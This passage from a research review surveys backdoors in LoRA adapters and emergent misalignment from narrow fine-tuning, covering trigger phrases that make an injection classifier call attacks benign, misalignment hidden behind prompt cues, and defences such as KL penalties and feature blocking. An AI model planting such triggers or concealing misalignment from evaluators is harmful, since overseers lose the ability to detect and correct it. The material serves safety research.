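There is no such pattern. Clean accuracy was highest with no restriction, and three of the five settings left the model close to guessing. The jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that training was unstable, which repeated runs with different seeds would help confirm. When the groups were chosen at random instead of by sensitivity, clean accuracy was about 82% and attack success was between 42% and 53%.

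### How far an adapter's trigger generalizes

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether text resembling the trigger would also set off a backdoor in an adapter, which the trigger-free inputs in BadMoE could not show. The adapters enabled small language models to recognise prompt injections, inputs meant to slip unwanted instructions to a model. The backdoor made the model label an injection as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.

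Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 was enough to give a backdoor in an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B an attack success rate of 100%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set, the usual check for off-target effects, was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poisoned examples.

Lelle then put about 40 other phrases in front of the injections and counted how often the model called the injections benign. The table gives the averages for Qwen and for the two Llama 3.2 1B adapters that learned the backdoor well. A third Llama adapter, trained with a different seed, responded to the trigger only about 30% of the time.

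| Text in front of the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1–8% |

If only the exact trigger phrase counts as on-target, the backdoor on Qwen spread to almost any RFC citation, but only weakly to other standards cited in the same form. Section numbers made little difference, since RFC citations without them still triggered the backdoor 81% of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

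Llama's adapters learned a different trigger from the same data. They responded to 84% to 90% of injections that began with the letters "per" and to 6% to 10% of the others. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer gives "perfunctory" the same first token, "per", as the trained trigger. The trained trigger in capital letters worked only 5% to 8% of the time. The poisoned examples and adapter settings were the same for both base models, so the base model helps determine the blast radius.

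These results also show that measuring distance by subject alone can mislead. For Llama, a nonsense phrase unrelated to internet standards was much closer to the trigger than a differently worded RFC citation. Testing only related citations would miss much of the spread on Llama, and testing only phrases beginning with "per" would miss most of it on Qwen.

The choice of trigger also matters. With "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the attack success rate on Qwen averaged 79% over three seeds. The backdoor still activated when the verb or the ending changed, but not on any of the other categories of phrase. This trigger consists of common words, and the model seems to have learned the combination instead of a single distinctive token.

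#### Spread and the strength of the backdoor

The spread also grew as the backdoor became stronger, though not steadily. One Qwen adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples responded to the trained trigger 53% of the time and to new RFC citations 26% of the time, a ratio of 0.49. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%, a ratio of 0.92. Dividing by the on-target change therefore did not correct for the difference in strength, and testing a weakened version of a defect could make the full-strength version look better contained than it is. However, these ratios come from one adapter at each strength, and an even weaker adapter, trained with 15 examples, had a ratio of 0.64.

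With 25 poisoned examples, halving the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 reduced attack success from 100% to an average of 53%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. This is an on-target effect, so it doesn't show that a smaller adapter better confines a backdoor of the same strength.

#### Where the adapter's effect arises

A user can remove an adapter as a single part, but these adapters changed seven matrices in every layer. To find out which changes mattered, Lelle ran a poisoned Qwen adapter on 30 triggered inputs and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the backdoor worked on 73% of the inputs.

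The clean and poisoned adapters differed most in the size of their gate matrices' weights. These matrices help control what passes through the feed-forward block, and replacing their outputs reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10% at best. The matrices that project the block's result back to the residual stream differed less, but replacing their outputs in layers 18 to 21 reduced the rate to 3%. Replacing the outputs of one type of attention matrix never reduced it below 47%. As with OLMoE's router, the weights that changed most were not the ones with the strongest effect on the backdoor, although this comparison used only one clean and one poisoned adapter.

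All of these tests examined one adapter at a time. *LoRango* (2026) shows in image generators that adapters that seem harmless when tested alone may behave differently when a user combines them.

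## Experiments that confine harmful training to an adapter, a layer or some experts

BadMoE's backdoor rarely appeared on ordinary inputs, largely because 99% of its training examples paired such inputs with normal answers. When every training example is harmful, the data contains no examples of when to behave normally, and the harmful behaviour can spread far beyond the subject of the training. Researchers have tested whether it still spreads when training can change only a small part of the network.

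### The insecure-code experiment

In the first experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new programming requests, which is the on-target effect. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

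The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of eight open-ended questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues also trained control models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None became misaligned in a similar way. Since the third control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the spread. They hypothesize that the model generalizes from the intent behind the answers, which looks malicious only if the user did not ask for insecure code.

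The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked those eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was about 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with the same eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, which is lower than the original 20% but far above the 0.2% after training on secure code.

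Asking for answers formatted as Python code raised the misalignment rate in every model that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers the model's weights, so the GPT-4o experiment can't show where in the network the change lies. The open model with the clearest effect, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and a third of all its answers were incoherent. To find out whether a local defect could have the same effect, researchers needed training data that worked better on open models.

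### A single rank-one adapter

The increase came from replacing the code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. Models based on Qwen2.5-32B then gave misaligned answers to between 18% and 39% of the general questions, and more than 99% of their answers were coherent. Part of the increase may come from training data that is more similar to the test, since bad medical advice is closer than code to bad advice about a marriage. But the models did not just repeat their training subject. For example, when the training advice was about extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport.

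The smallest change tested was a single rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model with almost 15 billion weights. The researchers attached it to the last matrix of the feed-forward block in layer 24, so it could only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The adapter has 18,944 trained numbers, with 5,120 in its column and 13,824 in its row. All the changed weights lie in one matrix, so this is a local defect in the strict sense.

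The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when the adapter was trained on sports advice, 16% on medical advice and 21.5% on financial advice. In all three cases more than 99.5% of answers were coherent, so the harmful answers did not come from a general loss of coherence.

The researchers also trained rank-32 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer, which have about 7,000 times as many parameters. Those models were misaligned 20.2% of the time after sports training and 18.8% after medical training. Confining the change to one matrix halved the off-target rate for sports but barely reduced it for medicine. The two set-ups also differ in strength, because the single adapter needed a higher learning rate and a larger scaling factor. A fair comparison of containment would also divide each rate by the on-target change. Even so, the result shows that a change to one matrix in one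 layer can have a broad effect.

The medical adapter could have stayed narrow if its row a had given values close to zero outside medical text. But the training data contained only medical questions, so nothing in training favored such a row.

#### Nine adapters and a division of labour

Another version had 170,496 trained parameters in nine rank-one adapters, each attached to the same kind of matrix in a different layer. After training on medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Each adapter multiplies a fixed vector by a single number, so the researchers could record nine numbers per token and look for patterns.

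They collected aligned and misaligned answers on medical and other subjects, and trained simple classifiers to use the nine numbers to distinguish between pairs of these groups. The classifiers separated good medical answers from bad ones with 69% accuracy and every other pair with more than 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Two of the adapters mostly tracked bad medical answers, and six tracked bad answers on other subjects. Strengthening each group of adapters separately produced effects consistent with this division.

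The split suggests that training on narrow data produced both a narrow change and a general one. Other experiments have tested whether training can produce the narrow change alone.

#### How later layers change the effect

The researchers also calculated a misalignment direction for each layer by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction at one middle layer of the original chat model made as many as 50% of its answers misaligned.

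The single adapter's vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. This is a slight similarity, since two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size. But when the researchers added each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations were more alike, with a cosine of 0.42.

Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector lowered the misalignment rate by 30%. Removing it from the whole residual stream at that layer lowered the rate by 76%, and removing it at every layer lowered it by 98%. Most of the harmful effect therefore depended on what the rest of the network did with the adapter's output, and an auditor who checked the adapter's vector against a known misalignment direction would have found almost no sign of it.

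#### Larger and smaller adapters

An adapter's small size may even contribute to the spread of harm. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a specific skill and instead strengthens something the model already has, such as a malicious character. If so, misalignment should be low at very low ranks, where the adapter learns little, and at very high ranks, where it can learn the skill itself.

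Cundy trained adapters of 18 different ranks from 2 to 512 on insecure code in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with three seeds each. The average misalignment rate did peak in the middle, at a rank of about 50, but the peak was only about 2% and came mostly from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks. The theory fits poorly with results from full fine-tuning, which puts no limit on rank. Full fine-tuning on harmful advice made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned up to 36% of the time. A low rank may therefore encourage misalignment to spread, but it isn't necessary.

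### Directions, weights and heads shared by different harmful behaviours

The misalignment direction found in the nine-adapter medical model also contributes to misalignment in the model trained on sports advice with rank-32 adapters throughout. Removing the direction from the sports model reduced its misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. Different kinds of harmful behaviour therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal direction.

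Other work supports this account. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute the spread to internal features that represent a misaligned character. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive the feature-overlap account and test it on several language models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the training prompts. They could also use the original model's activations on particular questions to predict how well aligned the answers would be after training, so the blast radius depends partly on the original model, as with Lelle's adapters.

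*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tests the weights themselves by using one narrow harmful domain to identify a small set of them, then setting those weights to zero before fine-tuning the model on that domain or another. Zeroing the weights reduced emergent misalignment in all the conditions tested and largely preserved the model's general abilities. Part of the spread of misalignment therefore depends on a small set of weights that several domains share.

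#### A search for shared attention heads

An attention module has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens in its own way. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for heads that matter in more than one misaligned model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on the medical, financial and sports advice, with rank-32 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices.

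For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of each of the 368 heads before layer 23 into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards that model's misalignment direction. They kept the five heads with the largest effect for each model. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. Chance is unlikely to explain this overlap, because all the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, and three random sets of five from the 96 heads in those layers would share only about 0.01 heads on average.

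They then tested whether the heads affect what the models write. While each fine-tuned model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the original model. As a placebo, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The misalignment rates, from 144 answers per condition, were:

| Training data | No replacement | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
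|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so the replacement did not lower the rates by garbling the text. The selected heads accounted for less of the effect in the medical model, where replacing them left the rate only 10.6 points lower than replacing random heads did.

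The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between the misaligned models. Haseeb and Tahir measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed harmful answer to a fixed harmless one. Replacing the three heads' outputs with those from the original model weakened this preference. Using outputs from another misaligned model restored between 59% and 119% of the lost preference.

Like the layer-2 expert in OLMoE, these heads may carry the effect of a change made elsewhere. Training changed adapters throughout the network, and a head's output depends on what it receives from earlier layers. The answers also came from only nine prompts, and the three models share a base model and a style of training data. A model trained from another base, or even with another random seed, might rely on different heads.

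### Does sparsity contain the damage?

A sparser MoE model uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token, which may help contain harmful training. If insecure code mostly passes through experts that specialise in code, training on it should mostly change those experts and not the ones that handle personal advice.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports less emergent misalignment in sparser models after fine-tuning Mixtral, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts per layer (25%), GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 (12.5%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 (6.25%). A later replication on another model reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1% misaligned even when training could change every weight.

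Three models are too few to establish a correlation. If sparsity had no effect, the models would still appear in the predicted order one time in six. They also come from three developers and differ in age, size and safety training, any of which could produce the same order.

The workshop study also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, which is a much closer test of a local defect than comparing whole models. Its abstract doesn't report the result. The experiment would show containment only if the chosen experts learned the harmful task about as well as the whole model does, with less misalignment on other subjects.

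#### A null result on Nemotron

The later replication used Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The model combines MoE, attention and Mamba layers. The Mamba layers compress the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. The experimenters trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure or secure code, using either adapters or full fine-tuning. They saved 34 versions during training and collected 1,200 answers to 24 questions from each version and from the original model.

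No version gave more than seven misaligned answers out of 1,200 (0.6%). That peak came halfway through adapter training on insecure code, and the count had fallen to one by the end of the run. Some kinds of harmful answers were about as common after training on secure code, so the insecure examples had not caused them. Nine of the 10,800 answers from the models fully fine-tuned on insecure code expressed a wish to be free from constraints, and none from the secure-code models did.

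The experiment had one seed per condition, so it can't show how much the result varies between runs. A language model judged the answers from only nine of the 35 versions. Answers from the other 26 were checked by keyword search and manual inspection, which could miss harmful advice in polite language.

The same null result would appear if the models had barely learned the behavior they were trained on. Suppose that in two models the off-target change is a quarter of the on-target change. If one writes insecure code 80% of the time and the other 2%, their misalignment rates would be 20% and 0.5%. The published Nemotron results don't rule this out, because they include the answers to the general questions but not how often the trained models wrote insecure code.

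Like Nemotron, Qwen3.8-27B combines Mamba and attention layers, and it hardly changed in EMERGE, while other models had mean shifts of up to 0.565. Domingues and colleagues suggest that adapters have less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because they miss the Mamba part of 48 of its 64 layers. Nemotron's adapters may have had less effect for the same reason, but this would not explain why its full fine-tuning, which could change every weight, still produced almost no misalignment.

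A null result from insecure code alone is also weak evidence about the effect of sparsity, because insecure code often fails to cause emergent misalignment in models that are not MoE. It caused none in the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, for example. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another group's finding that Qwen3-32B, also not an MoE model, showed 0% misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on harmful medical advice.

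#### Harmless training and safety in MoE models

Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, trained models on harmless maths problems and measured how much more often they then complied with malicious requests. This study is also often cited for the protective effect of sparsity, but such compliance is different from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, and that their insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

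The study compared three ordinary models with three MoE models. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, the changes in the rate of harmful answers were:

| Ordinary model / MoE model | Change in ordinary model | Change in MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen1.5-MoE | +10.4% | −1.2% |
| Phi3-4B / Phi-3.5-MoE | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +3.7% | +7.7% |
| All three pairs | +5.5% | +2.3% |

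The overall advantage of the MoE models comes from the first pair, which compares models from different generations. Without it, the ordinary models worsen by an average of 3.0% and the MoE models by 4.1%. Mixtral did worse than Mistral on all three sets of problems.

Yan and colleagues also looked for neurons that were among the most active on both maths problems and malicious requests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83.3% of layers had none, while every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B had some. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about ten times as many feed-forward neurons per layer, so its lists of most active neurons would overlap less even by chance. This weakens the case, made from these results, that MoE models keep safety in separate compartments. The comparison also does not show whether training on one kind of prompt leaves the other's neurons unaffected.

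*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) compared the routing of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and found that it changed even when the training data were harmless. Harmful training data changed it more, and larger changes went with larger losses of safety. If training on one subject changes which experts handle another, leaving the second subject's experts unchanged does not guarantee that behaviour on it stays the same.

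#### The two models that became misaligned most consistently

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest comparison, training 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows the score after secure-code training minus the score after insecure-code training, for two random seeds. An asterisk means the insecure code made the model significantly more misaligned than the secure code did.

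| Model | Design | Total weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MoE | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | MoE | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | MoE | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MoE | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ordinary | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | ordinary | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | MoE | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
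| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | MoE | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MoE | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 8 | 0.07 | no data |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | ordinary | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, became more misaligned with both seeds, while none of the five non-MoE models did. An MoE architecture therefore does not prevent emergent misalignment.

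The degree of sparsity does not explain the pattern either. DeepSeek-V3.1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts in a layer and GPT-OSS-120B selects 4 of 128, about 3% in each case. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect in the table and GPT-OSS-120B had almost none. Qwen3-235B and the Qwen3-30B models all select 8 of 128, but only Qwen3-235B was consistently affected.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67 when they included GPT-4o, at an estimated 200 billion weights. They acknowledge that the two most affected models could account for much of this correlation. The correlation also depends on counting all the weights in an MoE model. If only the weights active per token are counted, about 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 22 billion in Qwen3-235B, the largest open models in the study are the two 70-billion-weight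 Llama models, and neither was consistently affected. The results are strong evidence against the claim that sparsity reliably contains the damage, but they don't show that size causes the spread.

Training on reckless medical advice gave an even clearer result. All 12 models scored worse for alignment afterwards, including GPT-OSS-20B and the Qwen3-30B models. Some of this change is on-target, because several of the test sentences concern people's safety. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 7 of the 12 got worse.

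The unaffected models may have learned the insecure-code task less well. Schreiber and Goldstein measured each model's progress as a percentage of its own change by the end of training. Every model that learns anything finishes at 100% on this scale, so the scale cannot be used to tell which models learned more.

The length of training also matters. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had completed on average 93% of their on-target learning before any significant off-target change appeared. Two models could therefore write equally insecure code and differ in misalignment only because one had trained longer after learning the task.

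#### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would change sparsity and as little else as possible. It would start with an MoE model and two ordinary models, all trained on the same text with the same safety training. One ordinary model would have as many weights as the MoE model has in total, and the other would have as many as the MoE model uses per token, because no single ordinary model can match both numbers. A second MoE model of the same total size that selects more experts per token would help separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of having experts.

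The harmful training would continue until all the models wrote insecure code at the same rate, and then for the same number of further steps. Matching the number of training examples is not enough, since the models may learn at different speeds. All the models would answer the same questions, and the same judge would evaluate their answers. Each model would also need its own control, trained the same way on clean data.

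The location of the trainable weights also matters. Attention in an MoE model runs on every token, so sparsity cannot limit the direct effect of an attention adapter. Schreiber and Goldstein put adapters on both the attention and the feed-forward matrices, so part of the change bypassed the experts. A decisive experiment would include runs that train only the experts, with attention and the router frozen, and runs that train only attention. If sparsity contains the damage, the sparser models should show less misalignment at the same on-target rate when training changes only the experts, and little or no advantage when it changes only attention.

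## Experiments that try to keep a harmful behaviour narrow

Training the rank-one adapters on harmful examples changed only one matrix, but the harm still spread beyond one subject. Other experiments target the behaviour more directly by adding a penalty or extra data to the training, or by tying the harmful examples to a particular context.

### Bad medical advice and nothing else

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary training does not produce this result. In a related research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner report that a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

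The first attempt diluted the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Misalignment on the general questions fell to 0% only when the bad advice was diluted about twelvefold, but by then the model also rarely gave bad medical advice (less than 5% of the time).

A KL penalty worked much better. GPT-4o wrote a parallel version of each medical example on another subject, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. Training then minimised the sum

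loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the other subjects

The loss is lower when the model gives the training answers higher probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages any change in how the model handles financial text, rather than rewarding good financial advice. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

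The experiment also tests whether the location of a change determines how far its effects spread. Soligo and Turner trained a rank-one adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector (a single vector added to the residual stream), each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. They trained a general version of each normally and a narrow version with the penalty. The two versions changed the same part of the network and had the same number of trained weights, but the harmful behaviour spread to general questions only in the general version.

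### Why ordinary training gives the general solution

Soligo and Turner compared the two versions in three ways. To measure efficiency, they scaled the trained weights up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general version reached a lower loss, and usually did so with smaller weights. To measure stability, they replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

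where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The loss rose faster for the narrow version. Finally, they took narrow models, removed the penalty and went on training. The models became generally misaligned.

The general version is better at predicting bad medical advice, which is odd because that is all the narrow version learned. In the discussion below the update, one of its authors suggests that a narrow model has to check internally whether a question is medical, and that rare failures of this check greatly increase the loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 on 95% of examples and 0.001 on the rest, while a general model gives it 0.7 every time. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45 against 0.36. A reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily,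 so the check should seldom fail. The author presented the idea as a possibility that still needed testing.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in slides on the work, add that for a given weight size, the general solution affects predictions of pre-training text more than the narrow one does. They also note that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and have not yet predicted how any new training will generalise. The reversion to general misalignment is more direct evidence. Narrow defects can exist, but someone has to train for them deliberately, because training an adapter in the usual way on narrowly harmful data will probably not produce one.

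The strength of the penalty matters too. Some models trained with a smaller λ also gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the experimenters scaled up the trained weights. Scaling did not have this effect on models trained with a larger λ. The weaker penalty had only reduced the general behaviour to a level the test could not detect.

### Other defences during training

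Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences that a company offering fine-tuning could apply to customers' data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, then measured misalignment on general questions and on new questions from the training subject. Averaged over the four datasets, with one run for each, the rates were:

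| Defence | General questions | Training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| "Evil" vector added during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The evil vector shifts the activations towards harmful behaviour during training, which reduces how much the weights must change to produce that behaviour. An inoculation prompt works similarly, but through text. It is a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that requests the bad behaviour during training and is absent afterwards. The selected benign examples were those that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

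The KL penalty also weakened the on-target behaviour here because it was applied to the harmful examples, whereas Soligo and Turner applied theirs only to other subjects. This penalty could also block harmless learning. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the new rules, but training with the penalty reached at most 1%.

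Adding benign data worked here, which seems to conflict with Soligo and Turner's experiment, where diluting the harmful data with far more benign data failed. The experiments used different base models, harmful data and kinds of benign examples, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Benign data might also lower the rate of misbehaviour on general questions by teaching the model when to misbehave, but this comparison did not test that.

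Stopping training early is a simpler defence. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it avoided most of the spread from insecure code but not from reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and they could not separate it from learning the task. Adversarial prompts still produced some misalignment in the early-stopped code models, but at rates similar to those of models trained on secure code, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment rather than just concealed it.

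### Blocking the features behind misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised changes in a few internal features instead of changes in the output. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. From the 500 features that had risen or fallen most, they selected 20 for which shifting the feature made the original model more misaligned and reversing the shift made the misaligned model less so.

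They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, value in the trained model − value in the original model)²

It is zero unless training raises the feature above its original value. For features that fall with misalignment, the subtraction is reversed.

Without the penalty, training for one pass through the financial data made 40% of answers to general prompts misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. The 20 features found with financial advice also worked for other training data. At a strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six subjects, while the on-target behaviour fell by 4%. Penalising 20 random features did not help, so the effect depended on which features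 were penalised.

#### Misalignment after longer training

The protection weakened when training continued. With a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data. The penalty itself stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 blocked features had not returned to their misaligned values.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of misalignment. One was that the autoencoder's features might have changed meaning during training. They thought this unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that each feature still does the same thing. Another was that layers after the penalised one might have learned to restore the behaviour. However, misalignment also returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, and it vanished when they replaced each generated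 token's layer-20 activations with the original model's. The harmful signal was therefore already present at layer 20.

The remaining candidates are other features in the same layer. A second search found 20 more that could produce or reduce misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the first set. Blocking a larger set of 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. Training had apparently produced the same behaviour through other features, as the feature-overlap account predicts if many features lie close to the harmful ones. Containment in a model trained this way is shown only for the amount of training tested, and further fine-tuning could undo it.

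### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common defences remove misalignment or leave behind misalignment that certain prompts can still trigger. They ran most of the experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the results concern how a test can miss the spread of misalignment, not where in a network the change lies.

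One experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if, and only if, the dish was fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The rate was 4.3% when it was asked for a quick way to make money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was asked whom to invite to a seafood dinner. These three questions were chosen as highlights.

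The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a cue, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. The cue was a system prompt that asked the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string:

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
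|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A small share of benign data was enough for models to pass the standard test, much as in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the best defence in that study also works by mixing data, so it might hide misalignment in the same way.

Benign training after the insecure code was more effective. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. This is only around ten answers in 2,400, so most of the misalignment seems to have gone. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which a model had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed its misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% remained on tasks where it acted as an agent.

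Another experiment reused a control from the original work on emergent misalignment, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions came with a similar classroom explanation. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the explanation alone did not cause the harmful answers.

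The defences narrowed the inputs that triggered the harmful behaviour, but when the cue was present, the harmful answers still covered many subjects, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

#### Containment without benign examples

Benign data gives a model a contrast between contexts in which to behave well and badly. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a model needs that contrast. He trained three models only on harmful medical advice, with rank-32 adapters in every layer. Every question asked for a reply inside start and end tags, and every harmful answer had them. The misalignment rates on the eight general questions were:

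| Model | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Models trained on the same advice without tags had rates between 9.5% and 23.5%. Adding benign medical examples to the tagged data made little difference, with rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. A consistent feature of the prompts can therefore hide misalignment, even if nobody intended it as a trigger.

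Containment was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen was misaligned 16.25% of the time without the instruction and 40% with it. The figures for extreme sports were 2.5% and 25%. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are harder to separate from general knowledge. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests he used 80 answers per condition rather than the 400 he states, so small differences between the rates mean little.

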